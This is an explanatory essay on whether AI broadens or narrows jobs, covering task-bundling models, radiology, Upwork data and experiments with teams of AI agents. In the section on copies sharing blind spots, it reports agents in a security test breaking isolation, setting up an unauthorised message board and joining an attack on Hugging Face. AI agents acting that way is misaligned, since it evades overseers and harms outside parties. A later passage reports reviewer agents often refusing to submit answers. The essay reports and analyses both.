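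The model probably overstates the cost of broad jobs. It assumes that no two tasks use the same skill, but someone who can analyse sales figures can usually write about them. If writing the report needed no extra skill, one job would cost 3 × 3 = 9 instead of 12. But the model also leaves out what specialists gain from practice, which would favour narrower jobs.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that theory alone cannot show whether AI will broaden jobs. In February they assumed that AI leaves hand-off costs unchanged, but expected more specialisation if it lowered them. By October their account included both a broadening and a narrowing effect, and they did not predict which would be larger.

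### Why some jobs split

In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans suggests that a machine with standard inputs and outputs splits a job, because anyone can pass work to it. A machine that relies on the worker's knowledge can widen the job, because somebody with that knowledge has to run it. Gans also finds that AI can change which tasks go together without automating any of them, by reducing how much people forget or leave out when they pass work on.

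*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole occupations. Employers hire people for jobs rather than single tasks, and the set of tasks in a job is its *task bundle*. In the paper's model, a job has two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one of them or do that task alone, leaving the worker with the other. In a *weak bundle*, the tasks are cheap to separate, so AI takes over one and the job narrows. Workers can then lose out, especially if customers do not buy much more when the price falls. In a *strong bundle*, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI makes the worker better at the whole job.

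In *The task is not the job*, published on Silicon Continent, Garicano explains why the tasks in a job stay bundled together. One reason is that firms often cannot tell in advance which task a customer needs. A call about a simple bug may turn out to concern a much harder account problem. Managers at a customer service company in Hangzhou, China, which had used its own AI model for two years, told Wu that separating routine from delicate questions would mean switching between AI and people too often.

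Tasks also stay together when doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient and read the medical record can interpret a scan better than someone who sees only the image. Finally, when several people or machines contribute to one result, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake. Banks and regulators want one accountant to sign an audit and take responsibility for it.

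Garicano's example of a weak bundle is the travel agent. Online booking took over searching for flights and issuing tickets, and employment in American travel agencies fell by more than 60% from its peak around 2000. Weekly earnings in those agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. He argues that they rose because the remaining agents kept the valuable part of the work, though some of the rise may only reflect the lowest-paid agents leaving.

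American government forecasters expect the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% over a decade and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6%. This fits a result in Gans's model, where a strong bundle of tasks can protect the senior job while automation eliminates the junior job whose workers used to do the routine part. Accountants might then do a wider range of work, while the profession employs fewer kinds of people.

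### What radiology shows

Radiology is the best-known test of these ideas, because in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists. In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that demand for radiologists has never been higher and that theirs is the third-best-paid medical specialty in the United States. He said they spend only 30% of their time looking at scans and the rest on other work, such as planning diagnoses and talking to colleagues and patients.

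That figure alone doesn't explain why radiologists are doing well. If AI did all the reading and nobody had to check it, each radiologist would have time for 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as many patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists unless demand rose by 43%. Garicano thinks demand for scans could rise enormously, for example if healthy people had whole-body scans every year. But growing demand would protect the jobs whether the bundle was strong or weak.

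The law may matter as much as the work itself in deciding whether tasks stay in one job. Ben_West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that patients are legally prohibited from replacing a human radiologist with AI. A ban like this keeps tasks together even when separating them would be easy. Ben_West also doubts that humans will stay better than AI at talking to patients, though the examples come from personal experience. Garicano could reply that such laws exist partly because somebody has to take the blame for mistakes, which is one of his reasons why tasks stay bundled. But lawmakers could change the rule without any change in medicine.

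The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, knew of no single task at which radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists was growing. He suspected that people can't fully describe a job as a list of tasks, and thought that doing so seemed plausible mainly for jobs we don't understand well. This supports Garicano's conclusion that jobs survive the automation of tasks, but it casts doubt on models that start from a list of tasks.

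A strong bundle of tasks may also weaken. The call centre kept people on both kinds of call because switching was hard, and switching would be easier if AI could pass a call to a human with a good summary. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of his July talk, Garicano thinks this is the real danger for workers. If coordination becomes easy, AI does more of the tasks and leaves shells of jobs, which more people can do for less pay.

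### AI that works and AI that advises

Neither of these models does much to explain who ends up doing the routine work. Ide and Talamàs address this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024; final version 2025) by adding AI to Garicano's knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve common problems and pass rare ones to experts. In their model, people differ in how much they know, and AI can know a little or a lot. It may be able to work alone, or only to advise a person who does the work.

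Suppose an AI only gives advice. Without it, a beginner can solve 40% of problems, an experienced worker 70% and an expert 95%, and anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve the easier ones. An AI that can solve 50% raises the beginner to 50% and doesn't help the others. One that can solve 90% raises both the beginner and the experienced worker to 90%. The beginner gains most in both cases. The expert gains nothing and may face competition as an adviser.

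AI that can work alone has a different effect. If it knows little, it competes with beginners for easy problems and passes the hard ones to experts, whose time becomes more valuable. If each question takes a tenth of an expert's day, as in the earlier example of the hierarchy, one expert can support 20 AI workers that each solve half of their problems.

If AI is knowledgeable enough, it can also replace the expert who answers questions from people doing routine work. Beginners then gain from cheap help.

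| | AI knows little | AI knows a lot |
|---|---|---|
| AI can work alone | Experts gain, beginners do not | Experts and beginners both gain |
| AI only advises | Beginners gain a little | Beginners gain most |

People with a middling level of knowledge are probably at greatest risk when AI works alone, because their knowledge is closest to the AI's. In the model, AI that can work alone raises total output more than AI that only advises. A rule that limited AI to advice would therefore help beginners but lower total output.

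Ide and Talamàs find that AI with little knowledge pushes people towards work that requires more knowledge, in smaller and less productive firms. AI with a lot of knowledge does the opposite. These results depend on computing power being scarce. If there were more of it than problems to solve, AI working alone would replace everyone who knew less than it did.

The model ranks all knowledge on a single scale, from common problems to rare ones. It can therefore predict whether people will need more or less knowledge, but not whether that knowledge will cover one field or several. An accountant who stops doing routine calculations and starts advising on tax moves up the scale, and so does one who starts advising on tax, pensions and company law.

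Early evidence fits both rows of the table. Garicano's talk at the Bank of Spain, *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), cited American payroll and vacancy data showing that entry-level work in jobs exposed to AI, such as junior programming, has fallen sharply since 2022, while older workers in the same jobs gained. Another study found that firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors and promoted more of their existing staff. The model predicts these results for AI that can work alone but knows fairly little.

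He also cited a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant helped the least experienced most, as the model predicts for AI that only advises. The two findings are therefore compatible, though economists still disagree about how much of the fall in junior work came from AI and how much from the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

### Are roles merging or splitting?

The best recent data on how people combine tasks come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint OpenAI and Upwork report, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the work in job posts into more than 400 standard tasks. They compared AI-related posts with all others. A post counted as AI-related if the client asked for AI skills or tools, or wanted someone to improve what AI had produced.

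| Measure | AI-related posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tasks | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Share of task pairs that were rare before generative AI | 8.4% | 2.4% |

A pair of tasks counted as rare if it appeared in fewer than 200 earlier posts. In 98.6% of the rare pairs, both tasks had been common separately, so most of these pairs combined existing kinds of work. For example, clients now ask one person to generate a video with AI, edit it and add motion graphics.

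This is modest evidence of merging. AI-related posts were more likely than others to contain three or four tasks, but no more likely to contain five or more. Even if a fifth of all posts were AI-related, the difference would raise the average number of tasks per post by only 0.03. Chin and colleagues compared two groups of posts from the same period, so their results don't show whether jobs on Upwork have become broader overall. Clients with more complicated projects may also be more likely to mention AI.

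After allowing for the type of work, clients offered only about 1.5% more per hour for AI-related work, but the freelancers they hired worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Clients seem to have been buying bigger projects from one person rather than a rarer combination of skills. This fits the first half of Demirer and colleagues' argument, that AI lets people take on more tasks without much more skill.

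Some merging does not appear in job posts. In 43 of 63 categories of work on Upwork, the category lost share if people often did that work with ChatGPT and gained share if they did not. Posts for writing articles and other content fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. If clients now write their own product descriptions with ChatGPT, their jobs have become slightly broader and a specialist has lost work. OpenAI's earlier finding that many work messages concern another occupation's tasks also suggests that some jobs are becoming broader.

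Evidence from China also suggests that jobs are becoming broader. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) covers 750 million Chinese job advertisements and reports that technical tasks increasingly appear in the same advertisement as coordination, documentation and compliance. Jackson described similar extra duties in American jobs long before generative AI. But the 2026 paper also warns that employers copy a lot of standard wording about reporting and teamwork, so longer lists of duties may not mean that anybody's job has changed.

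To test their theory, Demirer and colleagues used a language model to put the tasks of American occupations in order, then matched the tasks with records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude. Tasks that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other, and a task was about five percentage points more likely to involve AI if the one just before or after it did. The average run of AI tasks was only 1.45 tasks long, so most "chains" were a single task. In a set of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, runs were also longer than chance would produce. These findings support the idea of chains, but they do not show whether jobs are becoming broader.

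To find out whether AI makes jobs broader or narrower, researchers would need to follow the same kind of work through the same firms before and after they adopted AI. Suppose an insurance claim used to pass through five people. If it now passes through three, AI has probably cut the cost of doing tasks more than the cost of handing work from one person to the next. If it passes through seven, with a shorter delay each time, AI has probably cut the cost of hand-offs more. Job advertisements can't distinguish these cases well, because both produce new titles and new combinations of tasks.

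If a country let AI read scans without a radiologist and hospitals there still had the same person read scans and talk to patients, something other than the law would be keeping those tasks in one job. Ide and Talamàs's model implies that beginners will eventually start to gain as AI learns more. If AI kept improving and firms kept cutting junior jobs, that would count against the model, or suggest that computing power was no longer scarce.

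Demirer and colleagues did not test their predictions about job boundaries, because firms and workers had not had enough time to adjust.

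## Would an economy run by AI agents still need specialists?

Radiologists and tax accountants specialise because nobody has time to learn every field. This limit applies much less to an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out many-step work with tools and little supervision. Once a company has trained a general model, another copy needs only the computing power to run it, whereas a new radiologist needs years of training. But copies of a model all have the same gaps in knowledge, while radiologists have seen different patients and make different mistakes.

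In the earlier example, the capacity formula N ≥ rK / k gave a minimum of 500 people for 1,000,000 units of knowledge. Suppose an AI model covers 900,000 of those units. A few backup files can then store what used to take 450 people. The other 100,000 units still need 50 people, and running a thousand more copies of the model does not reduce that number.

A second model would help if its gaps were different. If each model missed a random tenth of the units, both would miss the same 1%, and five people could cover those. But if their gaps were as closely correlated as leading models' errors were in the study of chemistry and physics questions, both would miss the same 8.2%, and it would take 41 people to cover them.

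These numbers are invented, and they leave out working time. Salotti's Mars settlers needed enough hours for all their work, and an AI economy would need enough computing power. If a few models held most of the necessary knowledge, computing power would probably limit the economy more than knowledge would. Such an economy could divide its labour very finely among copies that all know the same things, so it would have little division of knowledge.

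### When human specialists beat a better AI

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an October paper from Google DeepMind, model an economy in which firms can employ people, AI or both. In their main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm needs both skills, and its competence is

2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing).

A coder working alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both would beat a coder or a writer working alone but lose to the two working together. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of human teams *mosaic intelligence*.

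Each person also has a coordination score, which determines how well a firm copes with growing. Output per worker in a firm of m people is

competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1),

where c is the average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from having more colleagues to deal with. Output per worker is highest when

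m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1.

Coders and writers have a c of 0.75, so their best firm has 1.75 / 0.25 − 1 = 6 members. With a c of 0.9 it would have 16 or 17. Competence multiplies output by the same factor at every size, so it doesn't change the best size. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

The example also includes coordinators, who score 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination. Adding one to a firm of three coders and three writers raises its output from 82.7 to 91.0, even though the coordinator is worse than the average colleague at both tasks and would come last in a test of individual skill.

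Imas and colleagues then let firms run any number of copies of one AI, at a cost of 1 each. The firms sell in a large market, where extra output barely lowers the price, and a small one that they can easily fill. The results fall into four regimes, the first named after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Regime | How good the AI is | AI firms | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | About average at the tasks and at coordination | About seven copies | All keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30 |
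| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at both tasks, with unchanged coordination | About seven copies | Specialists serve the small market for 0.39, and coordinators work with AI for 0.48 |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best people at every task | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep their jobs, and some coordinators lose theirs |
| Superintelligence | Better than everyone at both tasks, with coordination above 1 | One giant firm in the large market | Specialists keep jobs in the small market, and coordinators lose theirs |

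The advantage of human teams depends on assuming that a firm is held back by its weaker skill. If competence were an average, a coder alone would score (9 + 1) / 2 = 5, the same as the pair, so the firm would not need a writer. The assumption is reasonable for software that nobody can use without instructions, but less so where strong work on one task can make up for weak work on another.

Their model also has only one kind of AI. If developers sold one AI that scored 9 at coding and another that scored 9 at writing, a firm could combine them just as it combines people.

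Human specialists keep their jobs alongside superintelligence partly because they accept low pay. In the main example, they will work for as little as 0.25, while a copy of the AI costs 1. When Imas and colleagues raised the specialists' minimum pay to 1 and set the AI's task skills at 4, all twelve specialists lost their jobs at once as the AI's coordination score passed about 0.85. Imas and colleagues also limit their result for superintelligence to AI that has only just crossed the threshold.

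Imas and colleagues' formula uses the same number, 1.75, to set the gain from dividing work for AI as for people. But in Becker and Murphy's model, people gain from dividing work because each has less to learn, and copies of a trained model already have the same skills. If the number were 0.5 for AI, the best size for an AI firm with a coordination score of 0.75 would be 0.5 / 0.25 − 1 = 1 member. Imas and colleagues call their formula a little "ad hoc" and say that the regimes are not forecasts. Experiments can measure how much copies gain from dividing work.

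### Do teams of agents gain from dividing roles?

Early evidence on teams of AI agents was mostly discouraging. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, keeping the tools and computing budgets the same. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent on financial problems that split into separate parts. On planning problems, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams whose agents worked separately and unchecked amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the results.

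Imas and colleagues use these results to argue that AI still coordinates badly. They also cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. But a failure rate alone does not show that one agent would have done better, and all these figures come from models that newer ones have outperformed.

Later work suggests that agents can learn to coordinate. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as a firm. A "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board, and the training rewarded every copy for the group's result. The full team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 tests, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. The team scored 37.0% on a test of professional work, compared with 21.4% for the single agent, but 41.6% compared with 48.3% on a test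 of computer work in a text terminal. Two other models without this training did worse as teams than alone on 12 of the 16 tests, though this may only be because they were unfamiliar with the tools.

Most of the trained team's gain came from the extra computing it used. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as many *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the whole team, it recovered about four-fifths of that gain. The team's main advantage was speed, since it finished in about a third of the time.

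The agents also changed how they divided the work during training. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. The lead typically wrote much of the program while others tested and reviewed it. Coordination took 12% of working time in teams with one specialist and 30% in teams with eight, which fits Becker and Murphy's assumption that coordination costs rise as teams grow.

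Every agent in these teams had the same training, so they differed only in their instructions and in what they had read and done during the job. In one project to build a chess program, one agent handled castling rules while another worked on finding checkmates. After three hours, each would know things about the program that the other did not. This division of knowledge lasts only as long as the job, but it makes hand-offs difficult again, because an agent has to condense what it has learned into a message.

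Assigned roles can also hinder a team of agents. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, compared two kinds of three-agent team on mathematics and science problems. In one, the agents were assigned to plan, carry out the plan and review the work. In the other, all three had the same general instructions. The assigned roles produced specialisation but did not make first answers more accurate. Teams without roles corrected wrong first answers more often in all five combinations of model and test.

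The reviewers were a large part of the problem because they often refused to submit an answer, so their teams got less feedback from the program that marked the answers. On 400 problems, Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced the team to submit an answer in every round, and the share of wrong first answers that it later corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. The difference between the teams came mainly from who could decide to submit, not from who did which task. A reviewer's caution would be more useful where checking an answer takes a lot of resources or a wrong one does harm.

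Roles can also develop without anybody assigning them. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave up to 1,024 agents identical instructions and six hours to rebuild large programs. With 128 agents, some began to choose reviewers who had relevant experience. With 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' work. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 passed 55.1%. Going from 128 to 1,024 agents added only about four percentage points, so the extra agents would be worth paying for only when time matters much more than computing costs.

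A given number of agents may do better split into small teams than working separately or in one large team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a small model 12 tasks, such as speeding up programs and writing formal proofs. A scoring program marked every attempt, and only the best one counted. Each team of ten shared a forum but had no roles or manager. The best result from ten teams beat the best from 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried one team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams did 8% to 30% better.

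Their explanation is that collaboration improves a typical attempt, while repeated attempts give more chances of a very good one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.51. On one task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

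Best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

Best of ten teams: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The formula predicts that the teams will do 13% better, and they did 17% better. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, and its members tend to copy one another until they all pursue the same solution. Using several teams works only when somebody can tell which attempt is best.

When Wang and colleagues put an agent in charge of assigning work, the teams did worse than teams without a manager on all three tasks shown. This seems to conflict with the Avalon results, where every team had a CEO. But Wang's workers could report only to the manager, while Zarov's could also talk to each other. Zarov and colleagues had also trained their model to work in such teams.

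One agent can sometimes play several roles by itself. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) reports that an agent using a mixture of roles matched a team's performance on reasoning problems with far fewer tokens. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that an agent picking from a library of written skills did almost as well as a team until the library held too many skills that were easy to confuse.

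The strongest reason for AI specialists may be that different models are good at different things. According to *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), teams of different models were up to 44% more accurate when each model took the role that suited it, and swapping the roles could cut accuracy by 36%. Babbage gave a similar reason for dividing work. Even if one model were best at everything, a firm would save money by giving easy steps to a cheaper one.

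### Copies with the same blind spots

Adding copies of a model does not help much when a problem needs an idea that none of them is likely to have. *Danus*, a system in which several agents work on one mathematical proof, produced 3,157 checked facts in five days, of which 664 supported the final theorem. *Danus* (2026) reports that extra agents found more ways to approach a problem, but kept returning to the same ideas when the solution needed one beyond what any single run of the model could propose. Better models will have fewer gaps of this kind.

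Agents can also reinforce one another's mistakes. In July 2026, during an OpenAI security test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues report that the agents shared false beliefs about how they would be scored. A person with a different background might have questioned those beliefs.

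Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated what happens when many scientists take advice from similar AI systems. Each of 100 simulated researchers makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about a project, and the value of each decision depends on some of the others. In the main version, each researcher has the expertise to test changes to only 10 of the decisions. They can also copy a more successful neighbour or ask an AI, which advises on the 10 decisions that involve computing.

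At first the AI gave everybody the same advice, which was to copy the computing decisions of whoever was doing best at the time. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. The community still ended up with better projects if researchers could make computing decisions almost separately from their other decisions and did not ask the AI too often. When the two kinds of decision depended heavily on each other, the advice helped little and asking often did harm.

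Narrow researchers gained more from uniform AI advice than broad ones did. Those who could test only 5 of the 20 decisions kept a small benefit at the end because the AI filled gaps for them. For those who could test 15, early gains often turned into losses because the advice made them settle too soon, when exploring for longer would have led them to better solutions.

Advice tailored to each researcher's other decisions helped in many more conditions. It helped most when researchers focused their own experiments on the decisions the AI did not cover. This suggests a role for human specialists even when everyone uses the same model, although the result comes from a simple simulation. The tailored advice also relied on the assumption that the AI could always identify the best single change to a project, a design Fazelpour and colleagues call highly idealised.

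Agents that do research create a different need for specialists, who have to review the agents' work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a short description of a field and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas of science and mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

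In their procedure, a fresh agent also reviewed each result. It will catch careless mistakes, but if it is a copy of the model that did the work, it may miss the same things. A proof assistant avoids this problem for mathematics because it checks every step mechanically, though somebody must still make sure it is checking the statement they meant to prove. Many laboratory results have no equivalent check. People who can judge such results would therefore become more valuable, even as agents took over more of the work that used to train those people.

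### One broad AI or many narrow ones?

In 2008, long before such agents existed, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the blog Overcoming Bias to debate how broad AI would be. Yudkowsky thought that a small project might discover a general design for intelligence, improve it quickly and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected AI to develop more like the rest of the economy, through many specialised tools and pieces of knowledge that firms would trade, so that no single project would get far ahead.

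In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI might consist of many services, each with a limited task. Together they could do anything a broad agent could, including improving AI, without any of them having wide-ranging goals.

Parts of all three positions have held up with general models. Yudkowsky was right that one system could be broad, and GPT-4 outperformed a model trained largely on finance at financial tasks. But companies needed vast amounts of human writing and money to build these models, and several competitors have models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected. People also still divide AI work into limited services, as Drexler described, since copies of one broad model may work as a lead engineer, a tester and a reviewer. However, developers now let some agents work for hours with little supervision, which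 looks less like a set of limited services. A model's breadth has turned out to be largely separate from how narrow a job its user gives it.

### Could AI gather scattered knowledge?

General models learn mostly from what people have recorded, but Hayek's argument against central planning concerned facts that change daily, such as which lorry has empty space this afternoon. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes much of this knowledge easier to record and move. It can read old paperwork, learn from sales records and vehicle sensors, and pick up some of skilled workers' habits by studying what they do. It can also take in far more information at once than any manager.

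Their model asks whether the manager of a local branch, such as a café, or the head office of the chain should own it. Ownership gives the manager a reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that effort would still pay off if the café left the chain. Head office, on the other hand, can make the cafés' decisions fit together. If head office cannot get the manager's knowledge, local ownership is always better. If it can, then with two cafés central ownership is certain to be better when

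λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ (lambda) is how many times more productive a manager's effort becomes when head office runs the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without head office. Central ownership is better if λ is above 1.3 when α is 0.1, or above 2.5 when α is 0.5.

Limited attention makes the test harder to pass. With N cafés, of which head office can handle only A, the condition becomes

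λ > (N / A) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.1, λ must be above 5.5 if head office can handle 20 of them, but only above 1.1 if AI lets it handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

They support this with examples from before generative AI. In the 1980s, headquarters software at Mrs. Fields, the American cookie chain, scheduled when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart used a satellite network to follow sales in every store, and its central staff decided what each one would stock. A tracking device can now report Hayek's empty lorry. But Mrs. Fields and Walmart were directing their own shops. Planning a whole economy is much harder because rival firms have good reasons not to share what they know.

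Some of the knowledge also does not exist until somebody needs it. The toymaker who would give up tin at a price of 25 may never have thought about that limit before the price rose. An AI could estimate it from past purchases, but those would be a poor guide if the shortage were unlike earlier ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI does worse in rare cases, and that distance, the law and people's wish to have a human decide could keep some decisions local. They also warn that central control gives people less reason to acquire knowledge.

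Systems made entirely of AI agents may also use prices. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for the chance to act, earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute, and develop specialised roles over time. Hayek thought prices were useful because nobody could know everything relevant, and agents that have each seen a different part of a job are in a similar position.

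### Skill with the hands

Production relies heavily on physical skill. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote that people were still more reliable than machines at folding laundry or buttoning a shirt, and that decisions that depend on such skills would stay with the person on the spot.

Carmakers are testing humanoid robots in their factories, and researchers have used general-purpose language models to plan a robot's actions. How many people these factories still need will depend partly on how often the robots fail.

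If a robot failed on 4% of parts, a line handling 10,000 parts a day would have 400 failures for somebody to fix. That failure rate might be acceptable in packing, where a person can pick up a dropped part, but it would be far too high in surgery or aircraft repair. Each line would also need people who could repair the robots, unless other robots learned to do that.

Once robots learn a skill, though, they could change how societies keep tacit knowledge. The laser builders Collins studied had to learn from people with a working laser, but a company can copy one robot's software to every robot of the same design in an afternoon. A skill would then no longer depend on enough young people choosing to learn it.

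Robots still have to learn their skills from somewhere, and this will probably be hardest for rare crafts. A robot that packs boxes can learn from millions of examples, but very few people make the mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines, and their employer has little reason to let a competitor film them at work.
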